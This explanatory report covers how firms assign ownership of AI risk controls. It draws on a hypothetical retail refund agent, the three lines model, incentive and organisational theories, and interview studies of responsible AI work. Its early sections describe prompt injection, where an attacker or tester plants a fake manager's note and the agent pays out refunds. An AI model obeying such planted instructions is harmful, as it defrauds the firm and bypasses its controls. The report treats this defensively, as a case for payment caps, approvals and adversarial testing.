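# How firms build and assign ownership of AI risk controls, and what is known about dedicated AI risk roles

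## What an AI risk control is and who can own it

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk control is a technical or procedural measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Examples include permission limits, tests before release, human approvals, monitoring and shut-off procedures. Companies that train AI models need controls, and so do the banks, shops and hospitals that use those models. In either kind of firm, someone has to notice the risk, pay for the control, build it and keep it working. These are often different people with different bosses, so explaining why a control was missing requires finding out who was responsible for it.

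The term "control" comes from general risk management. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, defines a control broadly, as any action that managers, the board or others take to manage risk and help an organisation reach its goals. The Australian Department of Finance uses the word more narrowly, for something that changes how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. A control in this sense may prevent, detect or correct harm. The narrower definition is more useful for AI because it excludes things like a published statement of AI principles, which does not itself stop a bad payment, though it may prompt someone to build a control that does.

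### The refund agent

Take a retailer whose customer-service agent, a language model that can operate software as well as write replies, has the power to issue refunds. A customer writes that a parcel never came, and the agent looks up the order and pays. An attacker can try a false story, or paste in text that looks like an instruction from a manager (prompt injection). If the trick works once, it may work hundreds of times before anyone notices. The retailer could use any of these controls, with amounts invented for illustration:

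| Control | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cap | Payment software rejects any refund over $500 and any daily total over $2,000 | With no daily limit, attackers split a large claim into small ones |
| Human approval | An employee must release any refund over $50 | Tired reviewers click through |
| Logging | The system records each request and payment | Nobody reads the logs |
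| Adversarial tests | Testers attack the agent before release and after each change | Testers miss an attack, or nobody fixes what they find |
| Shut-off | Staff can cut the agent off from the payment system | Nobody on duty has the authority to use it |

The controls depend on one another. If fraud runs for three days before someone reads the logs and cuts the agent off, the daily limit holds the loss to $6,000, however convincing the attacker's story is. Without a daily limit, the loss depends on how fast the attacker can make requests. But honest customers will also reach the limit on a busy day, so someone has to decide whether the protection is worth that inconvenience.

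The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's infocomm regulator IMDA, advises firms to prefer hard limits to written instructions. A line in an agent's prompt forbidding large refunds is a weak control, because an attacker will try to persuade the model to ignore it. Payment software that rejects large refunds will block them even if the attacker succeeds.

Not every action needs human approval, either. In one of the regulator's case studies, the software company Dayos scored its internal IT requests on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.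 Similarly, the retailer might let its agent make a $20 payment alone but refer a $200 payment to a person.

### Risk owners, control owners and decision rights

The risk owner decides how much of a risk to accept and answers for the result. IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* reproduces the definition from ISO Guide 73, an international standard for risk vocabulary, which requires the owner to have both accountability and authority. Packt's *Risk owners and control owners*, a guide for certification candidates, adds that each risk should have a single owner, senior enough to provide the budget and order the response. For the refund agent, the natural candidate is the head of customer service, who wanted the agent.

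A control owner has the smaller job of building a particular control and keeping it working. Open Exam Prep's *Risk and Control Ownership*, a study page for security managers, makes the same distinction and notes that the security manager is by default neither kind of owner. The retailer's payment cap would probably belong to the payments engineers, the approvals to a supervisor on the refunds desk, and the adversarial tests to the security team. The head of customer service, who answers for the fraud, may have authority over only the supervisor and would then have to ask other departments for the other two controls.

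A decision right is formal authority to approve, delay or stop a system, rather than just advise on it. The person who holds it may not be the person who owns the risk. For example, a security lead may have the power to shut off the refund agent without owning the risk. A head of customer service may formally own the risk but decide very little if the chief executive has already announced the launch date.

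PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, divides responsibility for an application that drafts internal reports. The use case owner is accountable for responsible use and human oversight, a technology risk team advises on controls, and an internal AI group designs, builds and monitors the application.

### From identified risk to working control

Suppose that before launch a tester gives the agent a fake note from a manager, and the agent agrees to refund $300. The firm has identified a risk, and the obvious remedy is to require a human to approve refunds above $50.

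The finding should go into a risk register, the firm's central list of known risks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each entry would name an owner, give the level of risk before and after controls, and set out an action plan with deadlines and resources. Work on the finding can first stall here, because an entry without an action plan shows little more than that the firm knew about the risk.

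An engineer has to build the approval step, so it becomes an item in the backlog, the list of accepted but unfinished work from which the product team chooses what to build next. The backlog also includes features that customers have asked for, and the team can keep choosing other items unless someone with a decision right has made the approval step a condition of launch.

A control can also stall over funding, even when everyone supports it. The software change might take an engineer two weeks, but the reviewers cost money every day afterwards. That money would probably come from the customer-service budget, which the retailer may well have bought the agent to reduce.

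Once the engineers have built the approval step, someone has to test whether it can be bypassed. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA tells firms to attempt disallowed actions and confirm that the restrictions hold. Testers would try to get $60 without approval, then try two payments of $30, then try again by email. If the launch date arrives before this work is done, the firm may ship anyway and promise to finish later. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Practical Manual for Establishing a Chief AI Officer and Implementing AI Governance* (2026) advises firms to record the reason, duration and repair plan for every such exception, which at least gives someone a date to review it.

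The approval step can pass a test and still fail in use. A reviewer who has seen 300 sound refunds in a day may approve the next one without reading it. An engineer may add a new payment route and forget to connect it to the approval screen. Campos and colleagues therefore want firms to track key control indicators, which measure how well a control works, and to set a minimum score for each. The retailer could mix made-up fraudulent claims in with the customers' claims and count how many the reviewers catch.

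Their scheme links that score to two other quantities. Risk tolerance is the level of risk that the firm commits not to exceed, and a key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. Once a firm sets any two of the three, the third follows. In their example, which they label fictional, a developer whose model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must hold its security at a specified level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the control falls short of its threshold, development stops until it improves. The logic is clear, but the numbers are hard to get. Estimating the odds of a cyberattack is much harder for a developer than counting refunds is for a retailer, and the paper acknowledges that linking capabilities to risk in this way remains challenging.

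This makes ordinary statements about controls ambiguous. A manager who says that a human approves large refunds could be describing a ticket, a finished feature, or a reviewer who actually catches fraud, and only the last of these saves the retailer money.

### The three lines model

The standard template for dividing this work is the three lines model, which developed in finance. Britain's financial regulator observed in 2003 that many firms already used "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a post by the risk software vendor Protecht. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published its version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. Its *Statements of Position* page lists a new text issued on July 8, 2026. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision kept the core structure.

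The first line is the people who run the business. At the retailer, these are the head of customer service and the product team, who own the refund risk and operate most of the controls. The second line is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and answers to the board. It stays out of management decisions so that auditors do not have to judge their own decisions. The lines are roles rather than departments, and the IIA accepts that one team or one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties.

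A chief risk officer sits in the second line. The NSW Government's *Risk Management Toolkit* makes the officer responsible for designing and coordinating the risk framework, and defines ownership of a specific risk separately. Some regulators require the chief risk officer to report directly to the board. Even then, according to the IIA, the first line remains responsible for managing risk.

Ownership is withheld partly because of a conflict of interest, since a person who has made a decision is badly placed to challenge it. Incentives are another reason. If the chief risk officer owned the refund risk, the head of customer service would benefit from the savings from a fast and generous agent, while the chief risk officer would be responsible for the fraud.

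However, first-line managers have targets to hit, which Protecht thinks the 2026 text says too little about, and an adviser with no right to decide may be overruled whenever a launch is close. Campos and colleagues try to strengthen the adviser's position with a six-part governance scheme. Senior managers own specific risks and follow set go/no-go rules, while a chief risk officer and a central risk team advise and challenge them. The firm keeps a culture in which staff can report problems without retaliation, the board oversees management, independent auditors test whether the controls work, and the firm discloses its risks and incidents to outsiders. Campos and colleagues borrow these parts from industries such as finance and aviation, and the scheme is a proposal that has not been tried at an AI company.

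### Where firms put the responsibility

A firm can place responsibility for AI risk in roughly four places, and it can combine them. Surveys can show how often firms choose each one.

The cheapest option is to add AI to the duties of an existing executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief data officer. The Japan AI Safety Institute accepts this for firms with few or low-risk AI uses, but warns that oversight becomes less independent and that the executive may focus on data problems and neglect rights and safety. For mid-sized firms that combine the roles, it wants a separate safety lead with authority to stop a system. In a small startup, the equivalent person should come from outside the product team and be able to block a release.

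The institute prefers that larger firms appoint a chief AI officer, a new executive who reports to the chief executive and takes a company-wide view. One person can set common standards, but a single approver may become a bottleneck, so the institute suggests that firms set target times for approvals.

A committee brings together legal, security, data and business heads. The institute's version meets at least monthly under the chief AI officer and either decides or advises, depending on the firm's rules. Whether it decides or advises matters more than who its members are. A committee with the final say can stop the refund agent, but if the agent loses money, it may be hard to find a member who is personally accountable for the loss.

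The remaining option is to leave AI risk with each business unit. This fits the three lines model best, since the unit has the budget and knows the customers. The institute argues, however, that scattered ownership produces uneven standards and makes firms more likely to discover risks only after the fact. The claim is plausible and would help explain why controls come late, but the institute supports it with reasoning rather than data.

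Job titles are a poor guide to who owns AI risk controls. A chief AI officer is in charge of AI across the firm, which in many versions of the job mainly means getting people to use it. The Japanese institute's version covers strategy, return on investment, risk, training and procurement, and ideally includes a veto over systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. That is a lot for one person, and the institute itself says that regulated industries should separate the oversight of AI from its promotion. It raises this objection about the chief data officer, but the objection seems to apply equally to a chief AI officer who must show a return. The role also complicates ownership. In the institute's sample chart for approving a high-risk use, the business owner does the work and the chief AI officer is accountable, whereas Campos and colleagues would keep the decision with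 the manager who owns the risk.

A head of responsible AI usually has a narrower role. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. The holder typically writes standards and reviews products, and may or may not have the power to block them. An AI risk officer is best understood as a chief risk officer for AI alone, who keeps the register, challenges risk owners and reports upward. A head of AI security deals with attackers. At the retailer, this person would run the adversarial tests and might own the shut-off, but would not specifically be responsible for checking whether the agent treats honest customers fairly. Firms use these titles loosely, so it helps to ask what happens to a launch when the person holding the title objects to it.

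Definitions and charts describe how the work should go. Whether it goes that way depends on three factual questions. The first is whether firms build controls before or after harm occurs, which requires dates for both the control and the incident. The second is who answers for a control when it is missing or broken, since this may not be the person on the chart. The third is whether appointing someone to a dedicated AI risk role changes when controls are built or who answers for them, compared with what the same firm would have done without the appointment.

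## Theories of why controls are built late and what a dedicated role should change

Economists and organisation researchers have proposed several reasons why competent, well-meaning people build controls late. Most of this work predates modern AI and concerns schools, factories and the space shuttle, so applying it to AI systems is an inference. The theories differ on what would happen if a firm hired a head of AI risk.

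### Rewards for visible work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill the skills on the exam and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the exam did not measure. The paper's mathematical model shows how the opponents could be right.

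In the model, an employer pays a worker who divides attention among several tasks. The employer cannot observe the attention itself, only an imperfect measure of what each task produced. With two tasks, the worker's pay is

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed wage, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, and α₁ and α₂ are the commissions on them. The worker also bears a personal cost of effort. In the version that drives most of the results, this cost depends only on total effort, so an hour costs the worker the same wherever it goes. The hours then go to whichever task pays most for one more of them. If features earn a commission and controls earn nothing, controls get no attention at all.

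The employer could also pay a commission on controls. But if the measure is noisy, the worker's pay will depend partly on luck, and a cautious worker will want extra money to accept that risk. For a single task the extra is ½rα²σ², where r is the worker's dislike of risk, α is the commission rate and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Rewarding a task therefore costs more when its measure is noisier.

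The absence of fraud is a very noisy measure of how well a control works. Suppose a control cuts the yearly chance of a large fraud from 5% to 1%. A team that builds it has a 99% chance of a year without a large fraud, compared with 95% for a team that skips it. A manager who sees such a year learns almost nothing about whether the team built the control. A new feature is much easier to judge because the manager can watch it work.

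A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the work well. Without a commission on features, the worker has no reason to neglect the controls. More generally, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for tasks that compete with it for time.

This would explain how a firm where nobody dislikes safety could still develop a demonstration-driven culture, in which people win money, promotion and launch approval for showing what a system can do but not for unseen protective work. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, protective work will shrink whenever the firm raises the reward for launches, even if it treats controls the same as before. Controls with measurable results, such as the share of fake claims that reviewers catch, should suffer less. The effect is probably smaller than the model predicts, because the model leaves out professional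 pride. Some engineers will fix an embarrassing hole in the refund agent even if nobody rewards them for it.

### Firefighting

Repenning and Sterman (2001) spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, trying to find out why firms so often abandon improvement programmes that work. The title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, came from an engineer at a car company.

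Their explanation begins by treating output as the hours people work multiplied by the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour yields. Capability comes from things like maintenance, training and documentation. It takes time to build and declines without upkeep.

When output falls short of a target, managers can press people to work more or give them time to improve the process. Pressing them raises output at once. When people run out of spare hours, they start to skip upkeep, and output rises again because capability takes time to fall. Some months later capability falls, the shortfall returns, and people have even less time for upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

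The article includes an example of why managers may not notice this. Suppose managers want the equivalent of six more hours of work a week from each person. Staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and process improvement. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and credit the pressure for all of it, so they overestimate its effect threefold. When capability later drops, the cause is months in the past, and they conclude that people are slacking again.

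At the retailer, the product team might skip the adversarial tests to meet a launch date, then spend the next quarter chasing fraud that the tests would have revealed. It would otherwise have used that time to test its next agent. The firm promotes whoever stopped the fraud, and people promoted this way tend to favour others like themselves.

Changing the bonus scheme would not be enough to fix this, because the team has no spare time and the solution makes performance worse at first. When BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, moved to planned maintenance, its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months. The later gains were large. One team there spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the plant from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. People on that team had known about the waste and how to fix it for eight years. An AI risk can similarly sit in a backlog even when everyone agrees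 on the fix.

The article's best numbers come from the chemical company Du Pont. At plants that joined its maintenance programme, the average time between pump failures rose 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell 20%. At 23 comparable plants outside the programme, the equivalent figures were a 5% rise in time between failures and a 7% rise in costs. The plants that joined may have had keener managers to begin with, so the programme may not explain the whole difference.

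If this theory applies to AI, the firms with the most incidents will have the least time to build controls. The damage from a rushed launch should also appear months later, perhaps after the people who rushed it have changed jobs.

### Normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after an O-ring seal failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how the agency waived its own requirements for the seals rather than stop flying to redesign the joint.

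The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. A group accepts a departure from its standard once, for reasons that seem good at the time. Nothing bad happens, so the departure becomes the precedent for the next decision. After enough repetitions it becomes the standard, and newcomers who object learn that it is normal practice.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan compares the loss of the space shuttle Challenger with that of Columbia in 2003, after insulating foam struck Columbia's wing. Before both losses, some warnings were mixed, with a damaged flight followed by an undamaged one. Others looked like freak events that would not recur, and still others came so often that they seemed routine. Nobody hid the problems, and people at NASA believed they had followed the rules. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with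 ambiguous problems that the shuttle appeared to tolerate.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38% (0.96^24).

Suppose the retailer's staff must approve any refund above $50. In a busy week the team raises the threshold to $100, and no fraud follows. A month later $100 is the normal threshold and somebody proposes $200. After a year very few refunds need human approval, although nobody decided to abolish it.

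So controls can weaken over time as well as be built late, and they should weaken fastest when things are going well. If Vaughan is right, the files from before an AI incident will often contain earlier warnings and a series of approved exceptions. Bonuses for caution would not help much, because the people involved sincerely think the system is safe.

The weakness of this theory is that researchers study organisations that relaxed a rule and then had a disaster. Many others must have relaxed a rule that really was too strict, and no commission investigated them. Vaughan raises a similar problem about NASA's reforms after Challenger, because the loss of Columbia draws attention to the reforms that failed, while any accidents the others prevented are invisible.

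### Costs that fall on other units

A team may understand a risk and still ignore it because the harm will fall on others. Schmitt (2024, current version 2026) applies this old idea to AI in *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite*. The unit that deploys a system keeps the benefits, while the whole organisation bears the consequences of a biased decision, a compliance failure or a scandal. Schmitt calls these consequences accountability externalities and expects them to leave firms with too little governance for the amount of AI they deploy.

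In a hypothetical example, a refund agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, and a control would cut that chance to 1%. The control would therefore reduce the expected annual loss by $80,000. The engineers have time to build either the control or a feature that earns $60,000, so the firm should build the control, which is worth $20,000 more.

But suppose the product team gets full credit for the feature and bears only a tenth of any loss. The control is then worth $8,000 to the team, so it builds the feature.

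| Who decides | Value of feature | Value of control | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm as a whole | $60,000 | $80,000 | Control |
| A team with all of the earnings and a tenth of the loss | $60,000 | $8,000 | Feature |
| A team with a tenth of both | $6,000 | $8,000 | Control |

The last row shows that a small share of the loss is a problem only when the team's share of the earnings is too large by comparison. A team that keeps all of the feature's earnings would have to bear at least 75% of the loss before it chose the control. Few firms could charge a product team $1.5 million for one fraud, but they could credit the team with less of the revenue or make the control a condition of launch.

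The same reasoning applies to the firm itself when customers or other businesses bear part of the damage. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a University of Maryland report, includes a paper on how such outside costs lead companies to underinvest in security. If the refund agent's failure would also cost customers $3 million, the control would be worth another $120,000 a year to them. A control that cost $100,000 a year would be worthwhile overall, but the retailer would decline to build it because it would save only $80,000. An executive who perfectly represented the firm's interests would make the same decision, which limits what any internal appointment can achieve without liability or regulation.

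### How a backlog grows

These pressures can do damage even when they are mild, because unfinished work accumulates. Suppose that testers, auditors and customers report 12 AI risk items a month and the engineers close nine. The engineers are dealing with three-quarters of what comes in, which does not look like neglect, but after a year the backlog has grown by 36 items. They would need four months to clear those items, even if nobody reported anything new.

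The mix of open items also gets worse, because engineers who choose their own work will tend to close items that are quick or that someone senior has asked about. The remaining items are disproportionately slow and dull, like an approval step that needs a budget for reviewers. A simple count of open items doesn't show this. It can also overstate the risk, since 36 badly worded warnings matter less than one payment route that bypasses the approval screen.

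### When waiting makes sense

Some of those 36 items may deserve to wait, because a firm that builds a control before it understands the risk may build the wrong one. Economists analyse such choices with real options theory, which covers when to make an investment that a firm can postpone but cannot easily undo. *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos et al., 2018) applies the theory to security spending, and a paper in the Maryland collection also uses it.

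Suppose the retailer does not know whether attackers can fool its agent. A control would cost $60,000 to build and is equally likely to save $160,000 a year or nothing. The average saving in the first year is $80,000, so building the control now is worth $20,000 on average over that year.

Alternatively, the retailer could test the agent for three months and build the control only if the danger turned out to be real. In that case the control would save $120,000 over the remaining nine months, for a net gain of $60,000. Half the time the retailer would find no danger and spend nothing on the control. The average net gain is $30,000, so waiting is better, even after counting the fraud that might occur during the tests. If the tests took six months, however, the average would fall to $10,000, and the retailer would do better to build the control at once. The example leaves out the cost of testing.

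Obsolescence can also justify delaying a control. A control worth $80,000 a year is worth only $40,000 if the firm will replace the underlying model in six months and have to rebuild the control. Repenning and Sterman mostly argue for earlier investment, but they accept that improvements wear out faster where products and people change quickly, and that some improvement efforts never find the real cause of a problem. AI products change very quickly, but permission limits in the payment software should still outlast a change of model. A filter tuned to one model's mistakes may not, so obsolescence is a better reason to postpone the filter than the permission limits.

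Uncertainty about a risk is as much a reason to postpone the launch as to postpone the control. A retailer that releases the agent to every customer while it studies the fraud problem applies this reasoning only where it is convenient. It could instead release the agent to a few customers, or set a low daily refund limit, and lose little money during the months it spends learning. The arithmetic behind delay also holds only if the firm can survive the loss, which is not true of every AI risk.

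Firms can have good reason to delay a control, which makes the evidence on timing harder to interpret. A firm that builds a control just after an incident may have been negligent, or it may have reasonably doubted the risk until the incident showed it was real. Records from before the incident can help distinguish the two cases. A firm that was waiting for good reason should have had a test under way, a date for the decision and probably some temporary limit in place.

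### What a dedicated role should change

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer the clearest argument for a dedicated AI risk role, although their model is not about AI. They extend it to two workers and ask how an employer should divide tasks between them. They conclude that each task should belong to one person, because sharing it exposes two people's pay to the same noisy measure. The employer should then give the hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and the easy-to-measure tasks to the other, even if the two are equally able. The worker with easy-to-measure tasks can receive strong bonuses without neglecting harder-to-measure work, while the other gets weaker bonuses and a lighter load.

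For the retailer, this means paying the product team for launches and paying a risk lead a fixed salary. The arrangement works only where the two jobs can be separated. A risk lead can design and run adversarial tests, but the engineers who build the feature have to write its code carefully themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that firms cannot always separate quality from output. If the risk lead needs those engineers to build the approval step, the request also ends up in their backlog.

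Schmitt argues for a more senior post, the chief AI officer. Cloud computing and the internet also changed whole companies, yet firms absorbed them into the jobs of existing executives. Schmitt thinks that AI is harder to absorb because of three properties:

- **Distributed accountability for judgment.** When the agent pays a false claim, the model's developer, the people who chose its training data, the team that configured it and the reviewer who approved the payment have all contributed.
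- **Upstream governance.** Choices about data and objectives shape what a system does before anyone deploys it. If the retailer tunes its agent to please customers, it has also made a decision about fraud.
- **Non-stationarity.** The system's performance changes after launch, as customers adapt and the inputs shift, so a single approval does not settle the matter.

Schmitt's four propositions build on these properties. The first is that firms should create the post mainly where all three properties are strong together, because an existing department can usually handle a problem that lacks one of them. For instance, if performance changes but nobody disputes who is accountable, engineers can handle the problem through monitoring.

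The second concerns how a firm assigns responsibility for AI. A firm will tend to add AI to the job of a data or digital chief whose remit is already growing and whose systems the AI depends on. If several strong executives control those systems, they will share the responsibility, and if no such executive exists, the firm will create a new post. Two firms with the same risks may therefore assign responsibility differently because they started with different executives.

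The third proposition, on effectiveness, matters most here. It is that a chief AI officer makes governance more coherent to the extent that the officer has a seat in top management, a budget and formal decision rights over AI. Without these, the appointment is unlikely to help and may do harm, because it adds another person with a partial claim to a decision that several executives already contest. At the retailer, the heads of customer service, security and payments might each assume that the new officer was handling the refund agent, even though the officer had no power to change it.

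In the last proposition, Schmitt predicts that combined jobs will become dedicated ones as AI becomes more central to the firm, and that dedicated posts will gradually disappear once the work becomes routine. Schmitt argues that where AI use is limited, it is more efficient to extend an existing executive's job than to appoint a chief AI officer, because the executive already has authority and the change avoids a dispute over who is responsible for what.

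The effectiveness proposition is plausible, but Schmitt has not tested it. The paper counts AI executives, but job titles do not show who holds a budget or a veto. The proposition is also about how coherent governance is, and a firm with coherent governance could still take too much risk.

Schmitt's proposal conflicts more deeply with the multitask model. Schmitt would give the chief AI officer five functions, including creating value from AI and governing its risks. Creating value is much easier to measure. If the board judges the officer on adoption and savings, Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that the officer will put value creation ahead of risk work, just as the product team did. The older theory seems more convincing here, at least for firms that pay executives on results. A separate risk lead would avoid the problem, but would be less likely to have the seat and budget that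 Schmitt considers essential.

NASA's experience suggests that a dedicated role also needs its own means of testing. After Challenger, a presidential commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office, but according to Vaughan, each space centre kept its own safety organisation, funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee. These organisations also could not run independent tests that might have challenged the engineers' assessments. Vaughan calls the wider problem structural secrecy. The people responsible for oversight depend on the project for their information, so they see the risk as the project team does. An AI risk officer who can veto launches but has no testers could easily approve every launch in good faith.

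Repenning and Sterman give reason to doubt that enforcement alone will work. At one firm in their research, engineers were too busy to follow a new development process, and the firm appointed "compliance managers" whose only job was to make them follow it. Elsewhere, engineers under similar pressure hid defects and called their weekly progress review "the liars' club". On this view, if a new AI risk officer adds forms and deadlines without freeing any engineering time, engineers will fill in the forms without doing the work the forms are meant to record.

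The backlog example shows what can happen when a new role adds scrutiny but no capacity to fix what it finds. If the new risk lead tests more thoroughly and the firm finds 16 items a month, while the engineers still close nine, the backlog grows by 84 items in a year instead of 36. The firm knows more about its risks, which is useful, but it has built no more controls than before. If the risk lead also raised closures to 17 a month, the backlog would shrink by 12 items over the year.

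All of these arguments depend on the firm wanting the role to work, but Meyer and Rowan (1977) do not assume this. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argue that organisations adopt many departments, titles and procedures because investors, courts and governments expect a proper organisation to have them and treat one without them as negligent. Their examples include safety departments, as well as No Smoking signs, which protect a building's owner from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them.

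Such structures often get in the way of daily work. An organisation can respond by decoupling, which means keeping the policy or post for appearance while the work goes on unchanged. It also tends to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan expect this especially where outsiders find it hard to judge results directly, as with schools and hospitals. The results of AI risk work are similarly hard for outsiders to judge.

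If decoupling is common, firms will appoint AI risk officers when regulators or customers begin to expect them rather than when their systems become more dangerous. The posts will have similar titles but very different powers. Launches will proceed much as before, and nobody will record how often the officer changed one. Outsiders would have trouble telling this from the powerless post that Schmitt warns about, because in both cases the officer has no effect on the backlog. A firm that sincerely wanted controls could fix the problem by giving the officer a budget and a veto, but a firm that wanted only the appearance of controls would have no reason to do so.

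A symbolic appointment can still become a real one. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall, and they note that people who publicly commit to such a structure often work informally to make things run properly. The retailer might hire a head of responsible AI to reassure its customers, and the new head might then start asking why the approval step is still in the backlog.

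## Interviews with practitioners: how risk work competes with launches

Most of what researchers know about AI risk work inside companies comes from asking the people who do it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of such work published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers interviewed practitioners in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 interviewees. They used surveys in 28 studies, workshops in 26, and controlled experiments in only two. Some studies combined methods.

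More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than the rest of AI development. This complaint appears throughout the period the papers cover, and most theories of late controls would predict it.

The count of 120 papers out of 161 doesn't measure how common the problem is across companies, though. If only one product team in 20 neglected this work, and each study interviewed 27 people picked at random from different teams, about three-quarters of the studies would still include at least one person from a neglectful team (1 − 0.95^27 ≈ 0.75). That is about the same share as 120 out of 161. The true share of neglectful teams is almost certainly much higher than one in 20, because most participants in some of these studies had the same complaint.

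Researchers often recruit participants through their own contacts and then ask those contacts for introductions (snowball sampling). The samples are therefore not random, and they probably include more people who care about the subject and have stories to tell. Most participants work in the United States or Europe, and only nine papers include anyone from Asia. Researchers most often study testing for unfair outcomes, explaining what a model did, and documentation. They have published much less on tasks such as securing an agent that can spend money. All nine reviewers have published studies of this kind themselves, and five work at Microsoft Research.

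### Time, staff and launch dates

Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI teams in many of the studies were badly understaffed. Senior staff steer hiring towards product development, and software engineers and data scientists spend their time on the core models, which leaves few people with the skills to test those models. Responsible AI staff compensate by working beyond their formal roles, and some burn out.

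The product team sets the schedule, and the people checking for harm have to fit their work inside it. Participants in *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025) said that unreasonable deadlines limited them to surface-level checks when they could have gone deeper. Leaders often resist risk work that would cost money or delay a launch.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology and consulting firms with at least several thousand employees. Colleagues said they were happy to help, and hardly anyone interviewed described open hostility, but one participant recalled then being told, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Leaders had set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations.

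Teams also tended to ask for an ethics review late, often after they had trained the model. By then any serious change meant a delay, and the reviewer looked like the cause. Participants had better experiences when they joined during design. A team can plan for the two weeks of engineering that the retailer's approval step requires if someone asks for it at that stage, but a request in launch week postpones the launch by two weeks.

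The companies in this study made decisions based on a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. One participant had been an intern at a firm that depended on user engagement. The intern's job was to find evidence that a safeguard would prevent enough harm to justify slowing users down. The intern never saw evidence that strong, and the firm's data systems were not built to produce it. The firm required such evidence for the safeguard but not for launches, so it kept launching. This is an example of the measurement problem from the theory of multitask incentives.

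The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff with little formal authority depend on personal relationships, and each reorganisation breaks some of these, even when the team survives. Some AI developers have disbanded the whole team.

Organisations can also fail to act on recommendations after a review is finished. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. That figure includes auditors who had this happen even once, so it doesn't show what share of recommendations organisations ignored.

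Start-ups find risk work harder than large firms do, according to Deng and colleagues. People in small companies often accept that they should test their models for bias, but they are trying to keep the company in business and have no specialist team to do the testing. Large firms can afford specialists, but their difficulty is more often that everyone assumes the specialists are dealing with the problem.

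### Testing after the scandal

The early studies contain the most direct interview evidence that firms build controls after harm. Deng and colleagues found that before about 2023, model developers who tested for fairness usually did so because of a public incident or because one determined colleague pushed for it. One study they cite, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), drew on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies. Those teams reacted to outside reports of bias rather than looking for bias themselves. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd described organisations that told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities".

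For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Their jobs ranged from engineering to law and marketing. Participants most often described their organisations as reactive, usually prompted to act by catastrophic media attention. When one participant raised algorithmic fairness at work, the response was "Whose job is this?"

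These accounts agree with one another, but they rely on memory, and people remember scandals more easily than routine tests. Someone who recalls that a newspaper story led to a new bias test may forget other tests the team already had. An interviewer can't check this without dated records.

### Promotion and demonstrations

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Product managers decide what a product team works on next and get the product ready for release, so they would choose between a feature and a risk control. One product manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff."

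The same manager was frightened by how many AI features colleagues were releasing with no tracking or audit. The manager's complaint was that people were told to stop but not how to proceed, so they couldn't ship and therefore couldn't win promotion. A risk officer who could veto launches but had no advice to give would make this worse.

In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% said it was unclear what responsible use looked like. The 77% and the 27% who ticked "none" add up to more than 100%, so either some people ticked both or there is an error in the figures. If the 77% figure is roughly right, incentives alone would not be enough, because many people don't know which controls to build.

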